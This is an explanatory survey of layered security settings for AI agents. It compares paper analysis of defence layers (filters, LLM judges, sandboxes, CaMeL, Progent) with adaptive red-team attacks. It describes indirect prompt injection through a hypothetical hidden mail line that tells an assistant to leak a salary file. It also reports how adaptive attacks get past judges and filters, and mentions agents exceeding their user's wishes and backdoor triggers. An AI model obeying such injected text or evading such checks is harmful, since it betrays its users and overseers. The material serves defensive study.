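# Testing layered security configurations for AI agents: attack success rates and the analysis of defence layers

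## Agents, defence layers and security profiles

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools that read data or change things in the world. Many agents read mail, web pages and shared files, so they take in text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant to make the agent act against its user. Developers respond by putting several defences around one agent, and often ship these defences as graded settings from permissive to strict. Someone choosing between two settings can estimate the protection from what each defence is supposed to stop, or can attack the configured agent and count how often the attacks work, though these two methods can give different results.

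### The agent loop and prompt injection

A hypothetical office assistant has four tools, which let it read mail, open files, edit files and send messages. An office manager asks it to read this morning's mail from the caterer, put the new price in the budget sheet and tell a colleague, Dana. The model at the centre of the assistant can only produce text, so it starts by writing a tool call, a short structured text that names an operation (read mail) and its arguments (the sender and the date). Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model works from. The model then writes the next call, and the loop continues until the sheet is up to date and Dana has her message. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025) splits this loop into eight stages, from parsing the request to reflecting on the result, though simple agents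 skip several of them. The loop matters for security mainly because whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text on which the model bases its next decision.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker can inject hostile instructions directly, by typing them into the channel meant for the user, or indirectly, by hiding them in content that the agent reads while doing a legitimate user's task. Suppose a thief controls the caterer's mail account and adds a line in white type below the prices, telling the assistant to send the staff salary file to an outside address before it does anything else. The office manager never sees the line, but it enters the assistant's context along with the prices, and the assistant may well send the file in its next tool call.

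Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, trace the weakness to the way agent software builds the context. The software joins trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single text, and the model often cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker needs little access to the model to exploit this. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed threat papers, and of the 77 that state what access the attacker has, about 79% assume the attacker has no access to the model or can only send it queries.

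### Where a layer can act

A layer is one defence acting at one point in the agent's work, and the caterer's mail passes several such points. Before the model reads the mail, software can mark it, for instance by putting boundary signs around the text to show that it is quoted. A filter withholds a mail that looks like an attack. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, has a milder variant in its "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a detector scans what tools return and adds a warning to the context if something looks like an attempted hijack. A cleaner deletes or neutralises the sentences that read like commands and passes on the rest, so the model sees the prices but not the line about the salary file.

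The model's training is also a defence layer. Developers train models to disregard instructions in retrieved content, and this protection is present whatever settings the user picks.

Other layers restrict what the assistant can do. If a task only requires reading, the software can remove the tool for sending messages, so the assistant has no tool for carrying out an injected instruction to send something. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the privileges a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. When the assistant has the tool, a check can examine each proposed call before it runs. A language model that does this checking is called an LLM judge. The judge in Claude Code's auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the tool results and the agent's own prose. This prevents a hostile email from addressing the judge directly and the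 agent from justifying its calls to the judge.

A sandbox limits what a running command can reach. It could restrict the office assistant to one folder of files and one company server. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a sandbox with a judge called Auto-review, which reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review considered the other 720 and refused seven.

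The last layer is human approval, where the software stops and asks the user. It may be the strongest layer when users are careful, but people get tired of clicking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one permission prompt had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. They may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result as an argument for its own product. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with a layer analysis that treats human approval as almost certain to stop a dangerous command.

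### Judging text and enforcing rules

Some of these layers reach a verdict about text, and a verdict can be wrong. That is true of filters, LLM judges, trained models and tired office managers. Tool restrictions and sandboxes enforce a rule whatever the model has come to believe. Microsoft (2025) draws roughly this line when it separates probabilistic from deterministic defences, and Anthropic applies it to Claude Code: instructions in a prompt influence what the model tries to do, but the surrounding software decides what it may do. If the assistant's message tool accepts only addresses in the staff directory, the salary file cannot leave for an outside address through that tool, however persuasive the mail was. (This assumes that the software has no bug.)

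The natural measure of a layer that judges inputs or actions is its miss rate, the share of harmful ones it fails to stop. Anthropic reported that the judge in an early version of auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted without any attacker involved. The reviewer in Codex refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three serious attack categories. But Trębacz and colleagues also report that red teamers misled it into approving commands, and do not expect this class of system to give deterministic guarantees.

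A rule fails differently, when it does not cover the path the attacker takes. The staff-only rule does nothing if the injected line asks the assistant to paste the salaries into a shared sheet that the caterer can open. A rule broad enough to block every such path tends to block legitimate ones too. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives a very small example with OpenShell, a runtime that can apply a permissive or a restrictive policy to an agent. Under the permissive policy, both attacks that used a permitted channel disclosed the secret. The restrictive policy denied network access, and neither attack disclosed anything, but both legitimate uploads also failed. Two runs per condition prove little about OpenShell, though the mechanism is clear.

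### Security profiles

A stack is an ordered set of layers that run together around one agent. A security profile is a named stack with its settings. It is usually one of several tiers, and the office assistant might come with three.

| Tier | What the assistant may do | Layers in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| One | Read all mail and files, edit any file, message anyone | The model's training; markers around mail and file text |
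| Two | The same | Tier one, plus a filter on incoming mail and an LLM judge that checks every message and edit |
| Three | Read all mail, edit files in one folder, message staff only | Tier two, plus a cleaner for tool results, a rule on addresses, a sandbox, and human approval for attachments |

Under tier one, the salary file is safe only if the model ignores the white line. Tier two adds two more chances to catch the attack, both of which depend on judgement. Tier three prevents the assistant from reaching the thief's outside address, but also from writing back to the caterer.

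Real products have similar levels of protection. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a profile in Codex as "a named policy" that combines rules about files with rules about the network. Codex has three built-in profiles: one keeps commands read-only, another lets them write inside the current workspace, and the most permissive removes the local sandbox restrictions. A separate setting, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls the approval policy, determines when Codex must stop and ask, so two users with the same sandbox can have different defence stacks.

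Claude Code has six permission modes. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode allows only reading without a prompt, while acceptEdits also allows file edits and common file commands. Auto mode runs everything subject to background checks, and bypassPermissions runs nearly everything with no checks. The other two modes are for planning and for locked-down scripts. Anthropic says that interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283, and that rules forbidding a particular tool apply in every mode.

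These modes do not follow a simple order of strictness. Moving from Manual to auto mode replaces a human approver with a classifier, and the names do not show which is stricter. Anthropic's experiment with the paid testers suggests that it may be auto mode, even though it prompts the user less often.

### Attacking a profile

Red teaming means probing a system as an attacker would to find its weaknesses. A static attack is a text written in advance and used unchanged against every configuration, as when the thief sends the same white line to all three tiers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text to suit each configuration. If tier two withholds mail containing obvious commands, the thief rewrites the line as a routine note from the accounts department and tries again.

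The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks judged to have reached their goal, under a stated threat model, number of attempts and success rule. If 30 of 600 hostile emails lead the assistant to send the salary file, the ASR is 5%. It is the field's usual headline measure, although studies define it differently. Benign utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when it is not under attack. The two measures need to be considered together, because an assistant that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but also a benign utility of zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *DefenseComposer* that a low ASR can simply be a side effect of an agent that no longer works properly.

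Most published measurements concern research stacks, which experimenters assemble from defences described in papers, and until recently most of those studies tested one defence at a time. Tests of the tiers that vendors ship are rare. In the most direct one, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each against Codex and Claude Code in July 2026. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the work, attacks on Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode (137 of 720) and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review (42 of 720). Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average in bypassPermissions mode, and none succeeded in auto mode.

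For Codex, the stricter mode cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds. The Claude Code result is less informative about what auto mode adds, because the attacks almost never worked even with the checks off. Most of the protection there seems to have come from the model. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to any of the configurations tested. Attacks tuned to Auto-review or auto mode might have produced a different gap between the tiers, or a different ranking.

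The gap also depends on the kind of attack. *Agent-Fence* (2026) tested research agents under standard settings and under settings loosened one dimension at a time. The figure for code-execution abuse rose from 0.22 to 0.49, while the figures for poisoned retrieval and manipulated planning changed by less than 0.10. Changing the permission mode may not help when the attacker controls the service that relays traffic between agent and model. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) tested four coding agents in several modes each, and none of them stopped the attack.

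The office manager's employer still has to choose between tier two and tier three. At tier three, the assistant could no longer message the caterer, so the added safety has to be worth that loss. The employer could estimate the benefit by multiplying the miss rates of the layers in each tier, or by attacking each complete tier and comparing the number of successful attacks. A sceptic would ask whether the two counts measure the same thing. The employer needs to know what evidence would justify saying that tier three is safer than tier two, and by how much.

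## The case for analysing layers on paper

The employer choosing between tiers two and three can learn a good deal before anyone has built either one. Layer analysis estimates a stack's protection on paper, using each layer's claimed or measured properties. The best-known version multiplies the layers' miss rates together, and it is easy to criticise. A stronger version instead identifies actions that the agent cannot take, whatever an attacker writes.

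### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose tier two's mail filter misses 20% of hostile mails, and its LLM judge misses 10% of the harmful tool calls that such mails produce. If the judge does no worse on the attacks that fooled the filter, 2% of attacks get past both. More generally, if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ and the layers fail independently, the joint miss rate of *n* layers is

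*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

Layers fail independently when an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other attack to get past the next. If layers fail independently, a few mediocre ones can provide strong protection together. For example, three layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8%.

*CivicShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots and applies the product rule to a "crescendo" attack, which starts with harmless questions and escalates over a conversation. Four of the layers apply to this attack. Patil puts the miss rate at 0.30 for a classifier based on the meaning of each message, 0.15 for a tracker that adds up risk over the conversation, 0.20 for an anomaly detector and 0.05 for human reviewers. The product is 0.045%, so about one attack in 2,200 would get past all four. These miss rates are estimates based on the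 literature, not measurements of these layers.

Patil states the inputs, so a reader can check them, and the last one, a 5% miss rate for human reviewers, looks doubtful. Patil bases it on the claim that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases. But the three automatic layers largely decide which conversations reviewers see, and a conversation that gets past all three has probably not been flagged. If reviewers never see such conversations, the joint miss rate is 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.9%, twenty times the published figure. The true rate may be between the two, because the design also sends some sensitive topics to a reviewer whether or not they are flagged.

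### Allowing for correlated failures

Patil does not rely on independence. Three of the four layers depend on the meaning of the text, so a well-disguised attack may fool all of them. To allow for this, Patil adjusts the product:

P(correlated) = P(independent)^(1−ρ) × P(worst layer)^ρ

Here ρ ranges from 0, when the layers fail independently, to 1, when they fail together. The worst layer is the classifier, at 0.30. Patil calls the formula a heuristic, and it does not follow from probability theory.

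The published results do not follow from the formula either. The table below compares them with results recalculated from the formula and from a version that uses the best layer instead of the worst.

| ρ | Published joint miss rate | Formula with the worst layer (0.30) | Formula with the best layer (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 1.2% | 0.47% |
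| 0.7 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.2% |

At a correlation of 0.7, the published figure is nearly double what the formula gives. A different value for the worst layer cannot explain the gap. Even if that layer missed every attack, the formula would give only 0.45% at ρ = 0.3 and 2.1% at ρ = 0.5. The paper's text and appendix do not explain the higher published figures.

The formula also has a flaw of its own. An attack has to get past every layer, so the joint miss rate can never exceed the miss rate of the *best* layer. If all four estimates apply to the same attacks, that ceiling is 5%, and the published 8.2% is above it. The formula itself goes through the ceiling once ρ passes about 0.72, because it moves towards the weakest layer when it should move towards the strongest. (If the reviewers' 5% covers only flagged cases, the ceiling is 15%, and 8.2% is at least possible.)

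This ceiling is more useful to an analyst than the product because it holds whether or not the layers are independent. A stack stops at least as many attacks as its best layer would alone, provided the other layers do not interfere with it.

Patil also expects low correlation because layers borrowed from different fields examine different features of a conversation. For example, a pattern matcher checks characters, while the risk tracker follows how the topic moves. The main text states that the correlation between two layers' failures is at most the overlap between their features, plus a small term, but the appendix supports only a weaker limit, based on the square root of the overlap. For dissimilar layers, with an assumed overlap of 0.05 to 0.15, this weaker limit is 0.22 to 0.39 before adding the small term. For two pattern matchers, it is 0.84 to 0.95.

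A second bound in the paper calculates a joint miss rate from the overlap between layers, but the result is far too low. Even with complete overlap between every pair of layers, it puts the crescendo figure below 0.1%, although layers that examine identical features could easily all miss the same 5% of attacks. Choosing dissimilar layers is still sensible, but the mathematics does not show how much it helps. Later measurements of how often layers fail together provide direct evidence on this.

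### Finding the missing layer

The multiplication can be worth doing even when no one expects the result to be accurate. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) do this calculation for an insurer's assistant that answers staff questions from policy documents and claims notes, using detection rates they describe as illustrative.

When a user types an injection directly, the model refuses 60% of attempts, the input classifier catches 70% and the output filter catches 50%. Together they let through 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 6%. When the instruction is hidden in a claims note, the model alone lets through 80% of attacks. Adding the input classifier only reduces this to 76%, because the classifier checks what the user typed and the attack arrives in a retrieved document. Adding the output filter reduces it to 42%, and adding a quarantine,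 in which a model without tools reads the untrusted documents, reduces it to 4.2%. A request for documents that the user has no right to see passes the model and both filters every time, and only access control on the documents stops it.

The 4.2% figure is only as reliable as the invented rates used to calculate it. The pattern is more reliable because it comes from where each layer sits. For example, even a very good filter on what the user types will do little about a poisoned claims note.

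Darapaneni and colleagues then list three ways the product rule fails. If the judge and the model come from the same family, one input can get past both. Two classifiers trained mainly on English may both fail to parse Telugu written in Latin script. And an attack can pass through the channel the quarantined model uses to report back, which reduces the design to a single layer. Their simulation matched the formula to within 1.5 percentage points, but it also assumed independence, so it checks only the arithmetic. They still consider the product the right starting point, because it shows which attacks face only one control or none.

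A coverage grid gives that information without any rates. The analyst lists the attacks down one side and the layers or profiles across the top, then fills in what is supposed to act where. For the office assistant, a few minutes' work produces this:

| What the hidden text asks for | Layers that can act in tier two | What tier three adds |
|---|---|---|
| In a mail: send the salary file to an outside address | Model training, markers, mail filter, judge | Cleaner, address rule, approval for attachments |
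| In a shared file: the same request | Model training, markers, judge | Cleaner, address rule, approval for attachments |
| In a mail: paste the salaries into a sheet the caterer can open | Model training, markers, mail filter, judge | Cleaner; the sandbox, if the sheet is outside the permitted folder |
| In a mail: tell the office manager a false price | Model training, markers, mail filter | Cleaner |

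The second row shows that tier two filters mail but not files. The last row shows a more serious gap. Neither tier has a rule against giving the office manager a false answer, because the answer involves no message or edit for the judge to check.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, builds a much larger grid from 116 papers. One side lists seven parts of an agent system: the foundation model, planning, memory, tool execution, coordination between agents, the supply chain of packages and tool servers, and governance. Chu calls these parts layers, but they are places to attack, not defences. The other side sorts attacks into four classes by the delay between planting the attack and the harm. In the first three, the harm occurs within one call to the model, later in the same session, or in a later session through stored memory. The fourth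 covers gradual drift and payloads that lie dormant in a model's weights until triggered.

Chu finds no published defence for seven of the grid's 28 cells. Three of the seven are for the foundation model, one for each delay longer than a single call. Two are for the supply chain, and tool execution and coordination have one each, for drift and dormant payloads. Chu reports that three of the empty cells contain documented attacks. There appear to be at least four, because Chu elsewhere places six papers in the cell for dormant payloads in foundation models, including work on hidden triggers planted during training.

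The survey gives a formal argument for these gaps. If a defence reads data from only one part of the system, and an attack's payload appears only in another, adding the defence does not change the chance of detection. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and many attacks do not meet the condition. The white line in the caterer's mail starts as mail text and ends as a tool call, so a judge that never reads the mail can still stop it. The argument works best for a payload that stays in one place, such as a dormant trigger in the model's weights, which a mail filter cannot detect.

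Chu did all the coding alone and claims accuracy only to within one paper per cell, so a cell with a single attack paper is weak evidence of a problem. The filled cells need even more caution because they record claimed coverage, which Chu treats as an upper bound. In Patil's similar table for CivicShield, at least three layers cover each of eight attack families. A tick in such a table shows that a layer could act on an attack, but not how often it would. An empty cell is stronger evidence than a filled one, at least when the analyst knows the stack well.

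### Excluding actions by construction

The best argument for layer analysis concerns rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model. If tier three's message tool accepts only staff addresses, its miss rate for messages to outsiders is zero. The joint miss rate cannot exceed that of the best layer, so it is also zero for these messages, even if every other layer fails. The calculation doesn't depend on an estimate of anyone's judgement. Two research designs, CaMeL and Progent, extend this idea to an agent's whole task.

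#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. It relies on a privileged model that never sees untrusted content and a quarantined model that has no say over the plan. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, and Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe how it works. For the caterer's mail, it would go roughly as follows:

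1. The privileged model reads only the office manager's request. It writes the entire plan as a short program: fetch the mail, extract the price, put the price in the budget sheet, message Dana.
2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the price, the quarantined model reads the mail and returns a value. It cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's full name, Capabilities for Machine Learning.
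5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. A policy might let a price from the caterer's mail enter the budget sheet but stop salary data from leaving the company.

The white line about the salary file reaches only the quarantined model. Even if it fools that model completely, the file isn't sent, because the program contains no step that sends it. Foerster and colleagues call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions.

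Control flow integrity does not protect the values that pass through the plan. The thief can still make the quarantined model return a false price. If the plan has a condition, such as messaging Dana only when the price has risen, the thief can also choose which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrate it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Such an agent's plan often includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice inside an advertisement and get the agent to click through to a hostile site. CaMeL's policies are meant to limit this kind of damage, but Foerster and colleagues left them out of their version. A policy can refer to a tool for sending email because the tool's meaning is clear, but the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

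The guarantee depends on several other assumptions. CaMeL trusts the user's request, so it does not help if someone tricks the office manager into pasting in a hostile one. The planner must also be able to set out the task in advance, so CaMeL works poorly for a request like "do whatever Alice's email asks", where the untrusted text specifies the actions. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company and propose extensions to the design, point out further gaps. CaMeL does not inspect the final answer, so a hidden instruction in a document could reappear in a summary and mislead the reader. Information can also leak through side channels. For example, if a program contacts a server once for each unit of a secret number, anyone reading the server's log can work out the number. People have to write a policy for each tool, and keeping these policies consistent becomes hard across hundreds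 of tools. When Tallam and Miller wrote, no one had formally proved that the interpreter enforces what it should. Agents also complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, and that loss has to be measured.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checkpoint between an agent and its tools without changing the agent. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, for example "allow Slack messages when the recipient is alice". The checkpoint applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing rules, and blocks any call that no rule matches. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

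A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. This policy is often too narrow. In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs access to more tools, but an attacker would also benefit from that access.

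Progent handles this by treating additions and restrictions differently. After a tool returns a result, a language model may propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the calls that the two policies allow. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the mail-reading and Slack tools is an expansion, which the approver accepts. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further update limits messages to that name and takes effect automatically. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If this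 misleads the model that writes the policies, it may propose allowing outgoing email, but the solver identifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore shrink but not grow, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

The proof is sound, but the protection depends heavily on the approver. Someone who accepts every request gives the attacker any permissions the fooled model requests. This is a realistic worry, because most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through. Fewer requests may help, and on the AgentDojo benchmark only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed approval. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues deliberately assumed an approver who accepts everything, and attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. This is evidence that the model wrote good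 policies, since monotonic confinement can't stop permissions from expanding when every request is approved.

Progent also assumes an honest user and an attacker who cannot alter the agent itself. It does not cover attacks on the agent's written answers, or attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee is only as good as the policies, which are easy to get wrong. It warns that hostile tool results could loosen a policy during an update. The solver check prevents this as long as the approver rejects the change.

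Neither design would reliably stop the thief from giving the office manager a false price. Updating the budget sheet is part of the task, so both the plan and the policy have to allow it.

### What testing cannot do

Analysing layers on paper requires only a description of the design, while testing them requires a working agent, a set of attacks and a way to score them. The employer can therefore discover that tier two does not check shared files while the design is still easy to change.

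A test also covers only a sample of possible attacks. If 600 hostile mails all fail against tier three, the true success rate for mails of that sort could still be as high as about 0.5%, at the 95% confidence level, and the result is weak evidence about other sorts. The address rule covers a whole class of attacks, including wordings and languages that no tester has thought of. This matters most when attackers adapt, because rewording the mail does not change the list of permitted addresses.

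Finally, a test set can omit the same attacks that the stack fails to defend against. Chu examined ten security benchmarks for agents and found none that tests attacks that take effect in a later session, or payloads that drift or lie dormant. A stack with no defence against such attacks could score perfectly on all ten. The coverage grid reveals the gap because the analyst lists the kinds of attack before checking which ones have been tested.

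### Premises a test could overturn

The miss rates are the premise most likely to be wrong. Patil simulated four of CivicShield's layers and found that they caught 70% of 20 attacks that Patil had written in the style of JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They caught 47% of 100 requests from JailbreakBench itself, so the joint miss rate rose from 30% to 53%. Multiplying miss rates measured on the first set would have given too optimistic an estimate. Estimates can also be too pessimistic. The simulated layers caught all 40 crescendo attacks, although Patil had written those as well.

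A test can also show that layers fail together more often than the analyst assumed, or that a layer rarely stops an attack it is ticked for in the coverage grid. Either result would change the estimate for tier two, where every layer relies on judgement.

Guarantees by construction are harder to overturn because a successful attack cannot refute a valid deduction, only show that the deployed system does not satisfy its premises. For example, untrusted text may reach CaMeL's planner through an error message, the interpreter may have a bug, or Progent's model may write a rule that is too broad. The office assistant's address rule depends on every address in the staff directory belonging to a member of staff. If the directory includes a mailing list for the summer party, and the caterer is on it, the assistant can send the salary file to the caterer through that list without breaking the rule.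 The analyst might notice this by reading the directory carefully, but an attacker with a working copy of tier three would have a good chance of finding it.

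## The case for attacking the whole configuration

An attacker facing tier three can send hostile emails, see which ones work and revise the others, and may find the hole in the address rule by accident. Testing with a fixed set of attacks therefore measures only how well a profile resists those attacks.

On this view, a success rate describes a profile and an attacker together. Write ASR(*P*, *a*) for the success rate of attacker *a* against profile *P*. The employer cares about the strongest attacker it can expect to face, so the figure it needs is

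ASR*(*P*) = the largest ASR(*P*, *a*) over all attackers *a* allowed by the threat model

The threat model limits what those attackers know and the resources they have. Any test tries only a few of them, so, sampling error aside, its result is a lower bound on ASR*. Lower bounds are hard to compare. Suppose the same fixed attacks succeed 20% of the time against tier two and 5% of the time against tier three. The strongest attacker might succeed 25% of the time against tier two and 20% against tier three, which would mean tier three adds little. Or the rates might be 90% and 5%, which would mean it adds far more than the 15-point difference measured in the test.

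### Known attacks and new ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, the US standards agency, published an early measurement of this gap in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that pairs ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in simulated office, travel, Slack and banking accounts. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

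CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red teamers write new attacks for this model. The red teamers developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks could not simply be fitted to particular requests. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in the other three environments. The average success rate across five attacker goals was 57%, but the attacks often got the agent to run a malicious script and rarely got it to carry out a large theft of files.

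Later studies found the same gap when they added defences to the model. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) got past all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the most successful fixed attack against each one succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

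Newer models are still much more vulnerable when attackers can revise their attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected hostile instructions from real web pages and tried them on seven models acting as browser agents. The original texts succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. When an automated attacker could revise them, with up to 64 attempts per task, they succeeded on between 30.66% and 95.41%. Some of that increase comes from having more attempts, but the order of the models also changed. The original texts succeeded less often against GPT-5.5 (0.49%) than against Claude Sonnet 5 (2.05%), while the revised texts succeeded more often against GPT-5.5 (65.23%) than against Claude Sonnet 5 (30.66%).

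### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to break published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security in 2026. Most of the twelve defences it covers had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

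Not all twelve protect agents. Two of them are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and two more were tested on prompt injection without any tools. The team tested the other eight on AgentDojo, where its main automated attack was a search. A language model proposed hostile texts, the program ran them against the defended agent, and the model used the results to propose more, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. The results for agents running on GPT-5 Mini show why the testers distrust fixed attacks:

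| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting (marks the boundaries of untrusted text) | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 0% | 75% | 77% |
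| Model Armor (filter) | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON (runs the agent a second time as a check) | 0% | 71% | 66% |

An employer who used only the fixed attack would find no difference between these configurations, including the one with no added defence. The adaptive search shows differences between them, but each figure comes from about 80 scenarios, so the margin of error is around ten percentage points either way. The Protect AI figure is not quite comparable because it leaves out some goals that the filter happens to make impossible. Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor appear to help on this model.

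Spotlighting does not help on every model, however. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding it lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 99%. A layer analysis of a Gemini agent that relied on spotlighting results from GPT-5 Mini would have been badly wrong. This is a good reason to attack the configuration that will run, with its own model and settings.

Nasr and colleagues mostly added one defence at a time to a model, so their main result does not cover complete security profiles. But they also found that combining several filters did not stop their attacks. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that layered filters which stopped ordinary attacks did not stop attacks designed for those layers.

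### What the attackers knew and spent

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. Their threat models range from full access to a model's internals to seeing only its output.

The actual attacks were more modest than this suggests. The team used its gradient attack, which needs access to a model's internals, on only one of the twelve defences, a jailbreak defence. Another attack trained a language model by having it repeatedly attack the defended system, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each sample. When the search attack on AgentDojo succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries to find its first success, depending on the defence and the model. It gained little after 100 to 200 queries.

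The search used some information that an outside attacker might not have. When it attacked filters, for example, it received the filter's confidence score. It also did better against MELON when it had the defence's paper and implementation details, succeeding 95% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 76% without information about how the defence worked.

The other attacks came from more than 500 people who took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. The organisers did not tell participants which defences were running, but let them watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Participants beat every challenge. They succeeded on all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

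That comparison favours the human participants, because it counts a scenario as beaten if any of them succeeded, while the search had one run at each. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Most individual submissions also failed. Against MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any model. A score of 100% here means that someone eventually succeeded in every scenario, which is worrying for a company with many persistent attackers but does not predict how likely a single hostile email is to succeed.

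### An attacker who sees only success

There are two objections to this evidence. The attackers may have unrealistic amounts of information, since a thief who has taken over the caterer's mail account cannot read a filter's confidence scores or watch the agent's reasoning. Human attackers are also poorly suited to comparing profiles, because nobody can rerun a competition in exactly the same way after changing one setting.

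*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated benchmark that responds to both. Its attacker can place text in something the agent will read, such as a bill or a review, and can count how often the agent then does what the attacker wants. A thief who diverts payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive. The attacker sees nothing else and does not know what the user asked for or which defence is running, although it knows from published research what kinds of defence exist.

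The attacker's budget is also small. The benchmark first scores some known attacks. A language model (Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments) then has six rounds to write a better one, using only the earlier texts and their success counts. A single text has to work across all the user requests that lead the agent to read the same document.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models, using three sets of tasks from AgentDojo. They repeated the tests for two of the models and nine of the defences on three further sets from AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. These are the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini, over 389 attack cases:

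| Defence | How it works | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the model about instructions in retrieved text | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundaries of untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
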